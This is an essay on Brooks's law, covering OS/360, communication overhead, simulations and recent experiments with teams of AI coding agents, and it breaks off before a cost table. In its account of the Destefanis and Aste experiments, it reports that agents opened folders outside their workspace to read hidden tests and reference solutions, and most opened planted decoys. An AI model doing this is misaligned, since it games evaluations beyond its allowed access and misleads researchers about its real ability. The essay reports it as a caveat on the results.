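# Brooks's law and the limits of parallelizing intellectual work

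## What Brooks's law says and why a late project gets later

Brooks's law is a rule of thumb from software management that adding people to a late project makes it later. It is named after Frederick P. Brooks Jr., an American computer scientist who ran the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s and published the rule about ten years afterwards. The law raises the wider question of how much extra workers can speed up intellectual work. Work is parallel if several people can do its parts at the same time, and serial if each step needs the result of the step before, so that extra workers can only wait. Most real jobs mix the two. The usual measure of the gain from adding workers is the speedup, which is the time one worker would take divided by the time the group takes. If a job would take one worker ten months, ten people who finish it in one month have a speedup of ten,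 and ten people who finish it in five months have a speedup of two.

The question now also applies to AI agents. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A developer can turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a means of running code, and running it in a loop where it acts, reads the outcome and acts again. An agent can carry out a task of many steps. Whoever holds the trained model can run many copies at once, so a company could add copies instead of hiring people. Whether ten thousand copies would finish a piece of research much sooner than ten depends on which of Brooks's difficulties come from people and which come from the work.

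### OS/360

In the early 1960s IBM staked its computer business on System/360, a family of large and small machines that would all run the same programs. Brooks, who managed the hardware, told the story to the software designer Grady Booch in 2007, and Shustek published an edited version as *An Interview with Fred Brooks*. By early 1964 the machines were on their way to the factory, but the software was "in an utter mess". Brooks planned to leave in September to found a university department, and he offered to spend the months until then helping to fix the software. Three small operating systems came out on schedule in February 1965. The big one, OS/360, went less well, and IBM's head, Thomas Watson, talked Brooks into staying another year. As Brooks remembered it, a first version came out in April or May 1965 and was slow, and a respectable one followed in November. He put the software budget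 at around $400 million in 1964 dollars.

More than 1,000 people, including clerks and secretaries, worked on OS/360 at its peak. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) estimated that the project took 5,000 person-years from 1963 to 1966. He admitted that the product was late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and performed badly until several releases after the first. When Watson asked him over lunch why software had been so much harder to manage than hardware, Brooks had no answer ready. He said in remarks in Wordyard's *Mythical Man Month* (2006) that finding one took him five years.

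*Why big IT projects go wrong* (The Japan Times, 2013) says that IBM kept adding programmers to OS/360, the problems got worse, and Brooks saw the connection. That may be true, but it is weak evidence for the law. IBM added programmers because the project was in trouble, so headcount and trouble would have risen together even if the newcomers had helped, and nobody built OS/360 again with a smaller staff for comparison. In his remarks on Wordyard, Brooks also called the project "phenomenally successful" despite its blunders. The case for the law therefore has to rest on his argument about how work divides.

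Brooks had published a version of that argument by 1972, and in December 1974 the trade magazine *Datamation* ran an extract from his forthcoming book. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1974) prefaced the law with the warning "Oversimplifying outrageously" and gave it the wording now commonly quoted, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

### Four kinds of task

Brooks's argument starts from the person-month (he wrote "man-month"), the work that one person does in a month. Managers used it both to price a job and to schedule it. It works for pricing, since three people for four months draw the same pay as four people for three. Scheduling with it assumes that people and months are interchangeable. *The Mythical Man-Month* limits this assumption to tasks that workers can divide among themselves without communicating, such as reaping wheat or picking cotton. If all the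 steps of such a task add up to W person-months, n workers finish it in W/n months, a speedup of n.

Work at the other extreme can't be split because each step depends on the one before. A pregnancy takes nine months however many women are assigned to it, so the speedup stays at one. Brooks thought that many software tasks behave this way because debugging is serial. A fault that stops a program early hides any later faults until someone repairs it.

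Many tasks fall in between. People can split them, but every worker has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, and those whose parts connect have to keep one another informed. This training and communication take time on top of W, so extra people still help, but n workers need more than W/n months. For planning purposes, a task is divisible when people can work on its parts at the same time and this added work stays small.

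When every part of a job affects every other part, communication grows roughly with the number of pairs of workers, which rises faster than the number of workers. At some team size, another worker adds more communication than work. The curve of months against workers therefore falls, flattens and then rises. Brooks put software in this category because a large program is a system of interacting parts. He sketched this curve and three others without citing measurements, so a manager can't use them to determine whether adding people to a team of thirty would still shorten the project.

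Brooks's rule was to schedule a third of the time for planning, a sixth for writing code and half for testing and repair. When he looked at conventionally scheduled projects, he found that few had set aside half the time for testing, but most had ended up spending it. Many had been on schedule until testing began. Optimism makes this worse because some of the many tasks in a big program must be done in sequence, and the schedule holds only if each one finishes on time. If ten tasks in a row each have a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them do is about 35 percent. So bad news tends to come near the end, and managers ask for more people when much of the remaining work is testing, which Brooks considered the most serial part of the schedule.

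### Twelve person-months

In Brooks's example, a manager estimates a job at twelve person-months and assigns three people to it for four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. The team reaches the first milestone after two months instead of one, leaving two months before the deadline. If the manager underestimated only the first part, the other three parts still need three person-months each, or nine in total. Finishing them in two months takes four and a half people, so the manager adds two people to the original three.

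The newcomers don't know the job, so one of the original three spends the third month training them. This takes three person-months that the estimate didn't include. The other two veterans complete two person-months of work, reducing the remainder from nine to seven. But the team must also re-divide the job from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the final testing. More than seven person-months of work therefore remain at the end of the third month ("substantially more," according to *The Mythical Man-Month*), and five people can do only five in the month that is left. The project misses its deadline, and Brooks concludes that the product is as late as if the manager had added nobody.

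The figures are the same in the magazine extract and the book, and they add up. But the conclusion depends on how much extra work comes from re-dividing the job and from longer testing, which Brooks never quantifies. The table tracks both teams in person-months, except where it gives dates.

| | Three people throughout | Two people added after month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work left after month 2 | 9 | 9 |
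| Work done in month 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Work left after month 3 | 6 | 7, plus any extra work |
| People from then on | 3 | 5 |
| Finishing date with no extra work | end of month 5 | 4.4 months |
| Finishing date with 3 person-months of extra work | does not arise | end of month 5 |
| Effort paid for by the end of month 5 | 15 | 21 |

Training alone doesn't produce the result. Five people complete the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months and finish at 4.4 months, which misses the deadline but beats the original three, who would need until the end of the fifth month. For the larger team to do no better than the smaller one, re-dividing and testing must add another three person-months, a quarter of the original estimate. That isn't an absurd figure for a densely connected program, but it is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. Even then, the two teams finish at the same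 time, although the larger one uses 21 person-months instead of 15.

Brooks argues that hiring makes the project later, rather than just as late, because an anxious manager repeats it. At the end of month 3, the team has still not reached the next milestone despite the hiring, and the natural reaction is to hire again. Each round requires another month of training and another re-division of a job that is further along. He recommends instead moving the deadline once, by enough that it won't have to move again, or cutting features openly before the team starts cutting them quietly through hasty design and skipped tests.

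Brooks's argument is weaker in a second version of the example. Suppose the first milestone took twice as long because the entire estimate was too low by half. Then 18 person-months remain, meeting the deadline takes nine people, and the manager adds six. Brooks leaves the sums to the reader but is certain that the outcome will be a poorer product, later, than the original three would have delivered. If one veteran spends the third month teaching, as before, 16 person-months remain at the end of it. Nine people would finish those at about 4.8 months, while the original three would finish at the end of month 8. For the nine to finish later than the three, the extra work would have to exceed 29 person-months, more than the entire job at its corrected size of 24. Even if all three veterans teach for the month, the nine finish at the end of month 5. Brooks does argue that a team of seven differs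 in kind from a team of three, because it needs an organization and another way of dividing the work. That is a good reason to expect a lot of extra work, but it doesn't show how much. On these numbers his certainty looks misplaced, unless the manager goes on hiring.

### Three costs against the time left

When the book was reissued in 1995, Brooks added a chapter, *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, that condensed it into short claims for readers to test. He writes there that adding people increases the total effort in three ways: the new people need training, the work has to be divided again, and more communication is needed.

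A new worker needs time before contributing, and others must spend time teaching. In Fortune's 2005 interview *Quoted Often, Followed Rarely*, thirty years after the book, Brooks said that only experienced workers can teach, so the project loses its best workers just when it needs them. The newcomers are useless for a while, then slow, and for part of that time they put errors into the product. In his worked example, though, they are as good as anyone else after a month. The book's *Notes and References* cite an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can absorb staff growth of about 30 percent a year. The team in the example grows by 67 percent at once, from three people to five, though a team of three is not a large project. In the same note, F. J. Corbató of MIT warns that a long project should expect to replace a fifth of its people every year,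 so even a team that never grows must spend time training newcomers.

Re-dividing the work takes additional effort, which is easy to forget because budgets don't list it. Brooks told Fortune that the team can sometimes simply split the existing units. Otherwise it has to move the boundaries between them, after which some finished work no longer fits.

The team teaches newcomers and re-divides the work once per enlargement, but a larger team has more people to keep informed for as long as it exists. This continuing communication is the main part of coordination overhead, the effort spent on communicating, agreeing and joining the parts of the work rather than on producing them. The longer testing in the example is also part of this overhead.

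Brooks never wrote down when these costs outweigh the help, but a condition follows from his own bookkeeping. Suppose the existing team would need T more months. The manager adds k people, one veteran trains them for t months, and re-dividing and coordination add X person-months of work. If the newcomers contribute nothing during training and a full share afterwards, the project finishes later exactly when

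(k + 1)t + X > kT

The left side is the work lost by adding newcomers, which is t months for each of the k pupils and their teacher, plus the extra work X. The right side is the work the newcomers could have contributed at full strength from the first day until the old finishing date. In the twelve-person-month example, k is 2, t is 1 and T is 3, so the left side is 3 + X, the right side is 6, and the additions do harm only if X exceeds 3. If the same team is one month from the end, the right side drops to 2 and the left is at least 3, so the two recruits delay the project through training alone. The word "late" in the law is therefore a little misleading, because the outcome depends on how much time remains, and a project can be badly behind schedule with years still to go.

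### The late project and the long chain

Popular accounts tend to give another reason for the law, which is that tasks can be divided only so far. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law*, for instance, lists this alongside teaching, learning and communication, and illustrates it with the saying that to reach water, you should dig one well a hundred feet deep, not a hundred wells one foot deep. The saying is sound, but it supports a different claim from Brooks's law.

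Brooks's law in the narrow sense concerns people who join partway through. It depends on the costs just described, and would lose most of its force if recruits already knew the project and fitted into the existing division of labor. The claim about serial work applies even to a team that was complete on the first day and has missed no deadline. Serial work sets a minimum length for the schedule but can't by itself make a project later, just as a second woman neither shortens a pregnancy nor lengthens it. Start-up and coordination costs are what delay the finish, and they can do so even when the work is easy to divide. A cotton grower who stops experienced pickers to train new ones on the last afternoon of the harvest will finish later. In software the two effects reinforce each other, because newcomers who must wait for someone else's result contribute less than the kT on the right side of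 the condition, so their costs outweigh their help sooner.

Directly after the law, Brooks makes the wider claim that the number of months a project takes depends on its sequential constraints, and the largest useful number of people depends on how many independent subtasks it has. He adds that a manager can always plan for fewer people and more months, but not for more people and fewer months. The last part is too strong if read literally, since two pickers clear a field sooner than one. It becomes true once the schedule is as short as the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Another job of twelve person-months might consist of twelve one-month steps, four of which must follow one another while the other eight are independent. One person can do the four sequential steps while two others split the rest, so the three finish in four months. Adding more people cannot shorten the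 job further, even if they need no training or meetings. The length of that chain is roughly what theorists mean by the serial depth of a task.

A large project can still need a large team. Brooks calculated that if people and months were interchangeable, a team of 200 would have needed 25 years to do the 5,000 person-years of work on OS/360. He then imagined a team of ten, each as productive as seven ordinary workers, and assumed another sevenfold gain because so small a group would waste little effort on communication. They would still have needed about ten years, and Brooks asked whether advances in software technology would have made the product obsolete by then. To have the system in time, IBM needed hundreds of people at once and had to accept the extra work of keeping their parts consistent with one another.

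## The cost of communicating and joining the parts

The amount of that extra work depends first on how many pairs of people have to keep each other informed. In a team of n people, each person has n − 1 colleagues. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. Two people make one pair, three make three, four make six and ten make 45. Doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Brooks added that matters get worse if three or four people have to meet to settle something.

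The count alone doesn't tell a manager when to stop hiring, because each new person also brings time to work. A simple model puts the two together. Suppose that keeping up with one colleague costs a person a fraction c of their working time. Someone with n − 1 colleagues has 1 − c(n − 1) of their time left for the work itself. The output of the whole team, counted in workers who never have to talk to anyone, is then

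n(1 − c(n − 1))

With c = 0.02, each colleague takes up 48 minutes of a person's 40-hour week. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for a job of 130 person-months.

| People | Links | Time left for the work | Output | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 92% | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 45 | 82% | 8.2 | 15.9 |
| 25 | 300 | 52% | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 780 | 22% | 8.8 | 14.8 |
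| 50 | 1,225 | 2% | 1.0 | 130.0 |

If each person spends a fraction c = 0.02 of their time communicating with each colleague, output peaks at 25 people, who produce what 13 would if communication took no time. A person joining a team of n adds one worker's time but spends cn of it communicating with the others, who together spend another cn on the newcomer. The net gain is 1 − 2cn, which reaches zero at n = 1/(2c). The 26th person therefore adds nothing, and the 27th reduces output. Halving c doubles the best team size to 50, but people on a team that size still spend about half their time communicating.

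A manager who cares about money would stop adding people well before the peak. Thirteen people would finish the same job in 13.2 months, using 171 person-months of labor. Twenty-five people would finish about three months sooner but use 250 person-months.

The formula assumes that the work is perfectly divisible apart from communication and that the finished parts fit together. It leaves out training and steps that must wait for other steps. It also counts communication only as lost time, although a good conversation can save someone a week. The value 0.02 is an illustration, and the results are not measurements of human teams. Output peaks because the formula assumes that everyone must communicate with everyone else. If each person instead communicates with a fixed number of colleagues, k, output is n(1 − ck), which grows in proportion to n without peaking.

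### Fewer links, and what they cost

Hierarchy is the oldest way to keep k small. If the 25 people form five teams of five, with members dealing only with their own team and the five leads also dealing with one another, there are 60 links instead of 300. At the same 2 percent per colleague, the 20 ordinary members keep 92 percent of their time and the leads keep 84 percent, so the output is 22.6 instead of 13.

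This works only if the boundaries between the teams match the boundaries in the work. If two people in different teams have parts that affect each other, their questions pass through both leads, and each step adds delay and a chance of misunderstanding. The parts still depend on each other even if the organization chart has no line between the people working on them. Brooks thought a tree was right for authority, since nobody can serve two bosses, but a poor description of who needs to talk to whom.

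The computer scientist David Parnas proposed in 1972 to change the product instead. His example was a small program that builds an index by rotating each line of a text, so that every word comes first once, and sorting the results. If the program is divided in the obvious way, by processing step, one module (a separately written part of a program) reads the lines, another rotates them, and another sorts them. Every module then depends on how the program stores a line, so changing the storage makes work for everybody. Parnas gave each module one design decision that was likely to change, and let other modules use that module only through a short list of operations, its interface. A programmer can then change how the program stores lines without telling anyone. If each of 25 people has a module that connects to four others, there are 50 links, and each takes less time because there is less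 to discuss.

Someone has to choose the interfaces before the others can start, and may choose badly. On OS/360, Brooks let every programmer see everything. In 1975 he accepted that precise interfaces were sound design but thought it disastrous to depend on getting them perfectly right. Twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right about hiding each part's internals and he had been wrong. His worry was still reasonable, because when two programmers understand an interface differently and can't see each other's code, the mismatch may come out only when they join the parts.

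Brooks's favorite remedy came from Harlan Mills of IBM. A chief programmer, whom Brooks compared to a surgeon, designs the program and writes the code. Nine others support the chief, including a deputy who knows all the code, a tester, a toolmaker and an editor. If each helper deals mainly with the chief, the team of ten has nine main links instead of 45. Brooks imagined putting 200 people on a large system in 20 such teams, so that only the 20 chiefs would have to agree on the design. There are 190 links among the chiefs, compared with 19,900 among all 200 people.

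However, each team designs and codes at the speed of one person, who has to be unusually good. If the first division of the system turns out to be wrong, two chiefs must redo their designs while eighteen helpers have little to do.

### Two agents and one link

Experiments with AI agents can test some of this more cleanly than human projects can, because a researcher can give the same job to one agent and then to several copies of it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. Each task consists of two features to add to the same library. The features are compatible, but in 77 percent of the tasks their human-written reference solutions conflict in the code they change. The solutions are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

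In the paired condition, each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. The two agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's files. Afterwards, a program merges their changes, and a small language model resolves trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features. The table gives success rates on the 652 tasks; the solo rates are calculated from the published counts of successes.

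| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 13% or 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

For Qwen3-Coder-30B without messages, the lower figure is the rate before the small model tidies the merge, and the higher figure is the rate afterward. Across all five models, single agents succeeded 1,039 times and pairs 558 times, or 46 percent fewer.

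Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between the two sets of changes for most of the models. Pairs whose first message contained a plan ran into conflicts 29 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the other pairs. But to avoid a conflict, agents only have to agree on who edits which lines. In one case, two agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, about line numbers in a shared function, but they never confirmed which default value a new option should have, and they failed.

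Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32 percent, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26 percent, communication broke down, for instance because a direct question got no answer.

The setup is harsh because the agents had to rely on each other's descriptions of their code, while programmers who share a project can normally look at the code itself. The experiment also compares agents only with agents, so it doesn't show that two people would do better under the same rules. It measures success rather than time, so a pair that fails more often might still finish sooner when it succeeds.

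A smaller test with 46 tasks varied team size. Success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. The decline resembles Brooks's curve but is slower than the number of links between agents would predict. If every link had to succeed independently, with a 68.6 percent chance each, three agents with three links would succeed 32 percent of the time and four agents with six links only 10 percent. If each agent after the first instead added one more such chance of failure, the rates would be 47 and 32 percent, which is close to the result.

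Three data points are too few to be conclusive. None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 46, so they are presumably averages. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, part of the decline would come from having more tests to pass. The pairs also did far better on these 46 tasks than on the full set, so these tasks or agents were not typical.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs of features as broken. This matters for the absolute success rates but less for the comparison, since a task that nobody can pass lowers both rates without changing their ratio. On 47 of the remaining pairs, they compared three arrangements of the same newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One agent solved 26, two agents under the original arrangement solved 13, and two agents using their own system, Relic, solved 28.

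Relic lets agents propose working rules after repeated trouble, such as a rule that nobody merges a changed interface without a review and fresh tests. The software then enforces the rules the group adopts. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to mean much, but the one between 28 and 13 is large, and both arrangements have two agents and one link.

### What larger teams talk about

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) ran teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents 1,902 times on small Python tasks, counting every message and logging nearly every use of a file. In one task, they split the specification of a single function into four parts and gave them to different agents, so the team had to combine them. In the other, each agent was responsible for one or more consecutive steps of a calculation and had to agree with its neighbors on what passed between them.

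On the first task, in one of the two rounds of data collection, the average number of messages rose from 6.1 with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. Messages therefore grew nearly twelvefold, while the number of possible links between agents grew from one to 28. Much of the growth came from an opening exchange, in which agents contacted each other once and then mostly kept to a few partners. The average number of messages each agent sent to each other agent fell from about three in teams of two to 1.27 in teams of eight. In one round, 90 percent of the pairs that ever communicated had done so by the end of the first fifth of the messaging period, though in the other round teams of eight took about three fifths of the period to reach that point.

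An opening exchange adds less overhead than the coordination the model above describes, because it isn't repeated every week. It would hardly matter on a job that lasts months, but these jobs were short, so it made up much of the communication.

The specification had only four parts, so in the runs with eight agents, half had no part and had to ask the others for everything. Those agents sent 62 percent of the messages. The jump from 28.5 to 71.3 therefore shows the effect of overstaffing a fixed job, which is relevant to Brooks's law but doesn't establish how communication grows as useful workers are added.

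To separate the two, Destefanis and Aste used a calculation with sixteen steps, enough to give every agent some work. Teams of four, eight and sixteen agents sent an average of 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages per run. The total stopped growing because agents in the largest team broadcast more and wrote to individual colleagues less. From eight agents to sixteen, messages to a single colleague fell from 34.6 to 12.2, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0.

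Broadcasting removes the quadratic growth in communication only if one counts messages sent rather than messages read. A broadcast in a team of eight has seven recipients, and in a team of sixteen it has fifteen. If everyone reads everything, the eight agents read about 121 messages in total and the sixteen read about 522. Each agent's reading roughly doubles, from 15 messages to 33, in line with the number of colleagues. Reading a short message may take a language model little compute, but the levelling-off in messages sent doesn't show that coordination stopped growing.

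Shared files had a mixed effect. On the task with the divided specification, requiring eight agents to coordinate through files cut the text they generated by about 42 percent, since one agent could write something once for all the others. On the chain of steps, where agents already passed their work along in files, the same rule increased the text by about 10 percent. Telling one agent in a prompt that it was the coordinator didn't remove any links between agents. Messages didn't center on that agent, and success didn't reliably improve.

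The most instructive failure came in an eight-step calculation. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. With eight agents, one per step, all ten runs failed, each time over whether to round the figures at every step or once at the end. The agent computing the tax was told to pass it on unrounded, and the next agent was told to round everything at the end. In smaller teams, one agent owned both steps and saw both instructions. The eight agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. Each part was correct by itself and the error lay in the interface, which is the problem behind Brooks's old objection to Parnas.

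The whole experiment carries a serious caveat, because agents could and did open neighboring folders containing the hidden tests and reference solutions. They read the tests in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77. In the eight-agent teams that averaged 71.3 messages, most file reads were of material outside the team's own workspace. All ten of those runs passed, but that is weak evidence of how well eight agents coordinate if some of them had seen the answer. Reading the solution may also have reduced the number of messages, since an agent that has read it has less to ask.

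Destefanis and Aste report that their main confirmatory results survive when they drop the affected runs. They also ran 244 new runs with decoys in place of the real files, and in 80 percent of these an agent opened the decoy that replaced the hidden tests. The new runs confirmed the findings about shared files and about naming a coordinator. All the new runs had eight agents, so they can't confirm how messaging grows with team size.

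### Managing the shared work

Two other groups tried to make larger teams work better by organizing the work differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, let all agents edit a single copy of the code. A manager agent divides the job and gives each engineer agent its own files. The engineers don't message each other. The system, STORM, tracks which version of each file an engineer has read. When the engineer tries to save a change, STORM checks whether any of those files has changed since the engineer read it. If one has, STORM rejects the change and returns the current contents so the engineer can try again. Conflicts therefore appear while the engineer is still working on that code, rather than at the final merge.

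The main test used 16 Python libraries with their working code removed but their tests left in place. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, raising the maximum number of engineers from two to eight increased the average share of tests passed per library from 71.3 to 87.1 percent. The share of all tests passed, which gives large libraries more weight, rose from 38.2 to 69.7 percent. The cost rose from $199 to $429, while the total running time stayed at about 13 hours.

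More agents helped here, in contrast to the decline in CooperBench. But each engineer had its own allowance of steps, so a larger team could do more work in total. The extra agents got more done in the same time, which is a benefit of working in parallel. This can't be treated as a speedup, because they didn't finish the same work sooner.

The comparison with a single agent is also less favorable to teams than the Sonnet results suggest. With Sonnet, the average share per library was 82.5 percent for a team with four engineers and 66.4 percent for one agent. The team did slightly worse than one agent with Qwen 3.6 Plus (70.5 against 75.3 percent) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (63.2 against 65.2 percent). When Liu and colleagues counted all tests together, the teams did better with all three models, which suggests that extra agents help mainly on large jobs. A single agent had 100 steps, whereas each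 engineer had 80 per task and the manager had another 50.

A cleaner comparison keeps the number of engineers at four and changes only how they share the code. When the Sonnet engineers worked in separate copies and merged at the end, they averaged 63.8 percent, nearly 19 points below STORM. With every model, engineers working in separate copies averaged lower than a single agent. This fits the CooperBench results, where agents also worked separately and combined their work only at the merge.

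In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) based their Surgical Team Model on Brooks's surgical team. The model sends most communication through a coordinator agent, so the number of links grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of with n(n − 1)/2. They first ran an ordinary arrangement of one to 32 agents on eight web programming tasks and counted tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents.

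That minimum marks the point where total token use begins to grow faster than the team. It doesn't show that eight agents finish sooner or build something better than four, so it isn't an optimal team size in Brooks's sense. Total tokens rose with every increase in the team. If a job includes a fixed amount of planning, adding agents lowers the average per agent even when the extra agents contribute nothing.

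They then compared the Surgical Team Model with two existing systems on five tasks. It completed 84 percent of the required functions, while MetaGPT, another system of agents with fixed roles, completed 51 percent. But it used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took nearly six times as long. In the comparison with Claude Code, a coding agent, it completed 85.7 percent and Claude Code completed 82.0 percent. It used about the same number of tokens on average and took a third more time. The token average includes one task on which each system is listed as using only 1,174 tokens, although they wrote 1,070 and 861 lines of code. A line of code normally takes several tokens, so something is wrong with that entry.

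Wu and colleagues didn't run their model with growing numbers of agents. The number of links grows linearly because of the team's design, and so far the claim that such a team scales better rests on that linear growth. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee lower total cost. A coordinator who must read every report can also become the slowest part of the team, as a chief programmer can.

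### Too many links, or poor teamwork?

Two agents do worse than one even though a pair has only one link, so the link count can't explain the loss. In CooperBench, pairs failed about as often when they couldn't send messages, so the time spent talking wasn't the main problem either. The same pair of Claude Opus 4.6 agents went from 13 successes to 28 when they had enforceable rules. In STORM, four engineers scored 19 points higher than four who worked apart. In both cases, the change was in how the agents kept track of one another's work.

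The model's ability also seems to matter. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests planning by teams of agents that act in a physical or simulated space. Average success across all the models fell only from 48.8 percent with two agents to 45.8 with three and 43.1 with four. Strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held comparatively steady, while a weak one, InternVL3.5-8B, fell from 16.9 to 7.7 percent. If the number of links between agents were decisive in teams of this size, the strong models should have done worse too.

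Most of the loss in these small teams therefore looks like poor teamwork, and the CooperBench decline should not be treated as a fixed property of AI agents. Du and colleagues describe a matched case from a larger job with eight agents. A team with assigned roles accepted 168 changes from its members but merged only two of the resulting proposals into the main program. With Relic, the team accepted 118 changes and merged 76 proposals. This is a single case, but over 360 runs with three models, teams of eight, with or without Relic, completed more of the required functions than a single agent did.

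However, the job itself limits how much better teamwork can help. In STORM, the manager tried to give each engineer separate files, but with four engineers, 22 percent of the first tasks still overlapped with someone else's. With eight engineers, 35 percent overlapped, and the share of changes that passed review fell from 81 to 67 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that how well the work is divided now limits team size more than their system does. Their manager agent seems to have taken a similar limit into account, since it used two engineers on the simplest libraries even when it could have used eight.

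## Tests of the law in simulations, cost models and project records

In the agent experiments, every team was complete at the start, so nobody joined a late project. Testing Brooks's law in the narrow sense requires comparing when a late project finishes after adding people with when it would have finished without them. A company can't run the same project twice, so researchers have used simulations to make this comparison. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick developed the best-known simulation model at MIT in the 1980s.

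### A late project in simulation

Abdel-Hamid and Madnick interviewed software managers in five organizations and combined their answers with published findings to build a model with more than 100 causal links. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, which extends the model, describes four connected parts: staffing, production, control and planning. The model simulates a project step by step, calculating how many tasks the staff complete, how many errors they leave behind and how many people the manager wants.

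The parts of the simulation affect one another in loops. The manager divides the remaining person-days of work by the remaining days, and hires if the result exceeds the current number of staff. A new hire completes half a task per day and a veteran completes one, but veterans lose time to training new hires. A larger team also loses more time to communication. Reviews catch some errors, and the staff have to fix the rest during testing. People who work overtime for too long become exhausted and quit more often, so the manager has to hire replacements, who also need training.

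Delays make these loops worse. In the extended model, hiring takes 40 days. Suppose eight people have 600 person-days of work left and 60 working days to do it. The manager needs ten people, so hires two more. By the time they arrive, the original eight have done 320 person-days of work, leaving 280 for the last 20 days. The project now needs 14 people and has ten, two of whom work at half speed.

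In the 1995 edition of his book, Brooks reported that in the simulation, adding people to a late project always raised its cost but didn't always delay it. New people slowed the project at first, and their work took weeks to make up the loss, so the project finished later only if they joined too near the end.

Abdel-Hamid (1989) ran the model on an actual project in *The dynamics of software project staffing* to test how far people and months were interchangeable. He found in other simulations, reported in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, that the rates at which people leave, arrive and settle in could add as much as 40 to 60 percent to a project's cost and duration.

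Hsia, Hsu and Kung tested Brooks's law in a 1999 simulation in which some tasks had to wait for others. According to their conclusion, quoted in Wikipedia's article *Brooks's law*, adding people always raised the cost but delayed the project only when enough of its tasks had to be done in sequence. Newcomers who have to wait for others take longer to make up for the time spent training them.

These simulations show that the extra work Brooks said new people create is enough to delay a project under plausible assumptions. They can't show that he was right about the extra work, because the modelers built it into the simulations. Managers recognized the structure of Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model, the model reproduced familiar patterns such as projects that stay "90 percent done" for months, and five case studies tested it in other organizations. But these checks only compare the model with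 what happened, and testing the law requires knowing what would have happened without the extra people.

Brooks objected instead that the model left out the work of re-dividing the job, which he had found considerable. He still called his law "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth", meaning the crudest useful one, and defended it as a warning to managers who hire by instinct. In the same chapter he described a simpler model by Richard Stutzke that gave a similar result. Stutzke had tested it on a real project that slipped midway, doubled its staff and still met its original date. This is one project, and nobody knows when it would have finished with its original staff, but it is a direct counterexample to the law as Brooks worded it.

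### Later than what?

The missing comparison is also the main point of *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, a critique by the software writer Steve McConnell (1999). He describes a typical case in which a team plans to finish in 12 months but admits in month 11 that it won't. The manager adds two people and moves the release to month 14. The product comes out in month 16 with features missing, and the developers blame the hiring. McConnell asks what the project was late compared with, since the 14-month date was a guess. He cites a Standish Group survey in which the average business system overran its schedule by 120 percent. At that rate, a 12-month project would take about 26 months.

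He adds that teams tend to think they are near the end long before they are. If a team that thinks it has three weeks left really has six months, newcomers have time to become useful. In Brooks's worked example, with three months left, the two recruits would delay the finish only if re-dividing the work and coordinating the larger team took more than three person-months. With six months left, those tasks would have to take more than nine person-months to cause a delay.

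This is a good argument against blaming every slip on new staff. It gives weaker support to McConnell's advice to "go ahead and add staff" to chaotic projects. A manager who can't tell how much work remains also can't tell whether newcomers will have time to make up for the time spent training them. McConnell calls Brooks's month of training "absurdly conservative" for a project only two months old, but a recruit who joins in month 11 has far more to learn.

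He also cites a study of British projects that were more than 30 percent over schedule or budget, in which about half the managers had tried adding staff. That shows how common the practice was, but testing whether it worked would require comparing those projects with similar ones whose managers added no staff.

### The price of a shorter schedule

Cost models address a related question, which is how much more a project costs if its manager plans to finish sooner with a larger team. In the 1970s, Lawrence Putnam fitted an equation to records of US Army software projects. It can be written as

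S = C × K^(1/3) × t^(4/3)

where S is the size of the program, K is the total effort, t is the development time and C measures how productive the organization is. Solving for effort gives K = (S/C)³/t⁴. For a program of fixed size, halving the time therefore takes 16 times the effort. Since the work also has to fit into half the time, the average team must be 32 times as large. Put the other way round, doubling the average team shortens the schedule by only 13 percent and raises the total effort by 74 percent.

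Barry Boehm published a rival model, COCOMO, in 1981, based on 63 projects, many of them from the aerospace company TRW, where he worked. COCOMO estimates the effort E in person-months and then a normal schedule of about 2.5 × E^0.38 months. Compressing that schedule to 75 percent of its length adds 23 percent to the effort. A later version, COCOMO II, drew on 161 projects and put the increase at 43 percent. Neither version allows further compression.

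The table shows what happens to a job of 100 person-months if the manager wants it in 10.8 months instead of the 14.4 that the 1981 formula gives. The last row applies Putnam's trade-off to the same starting point.

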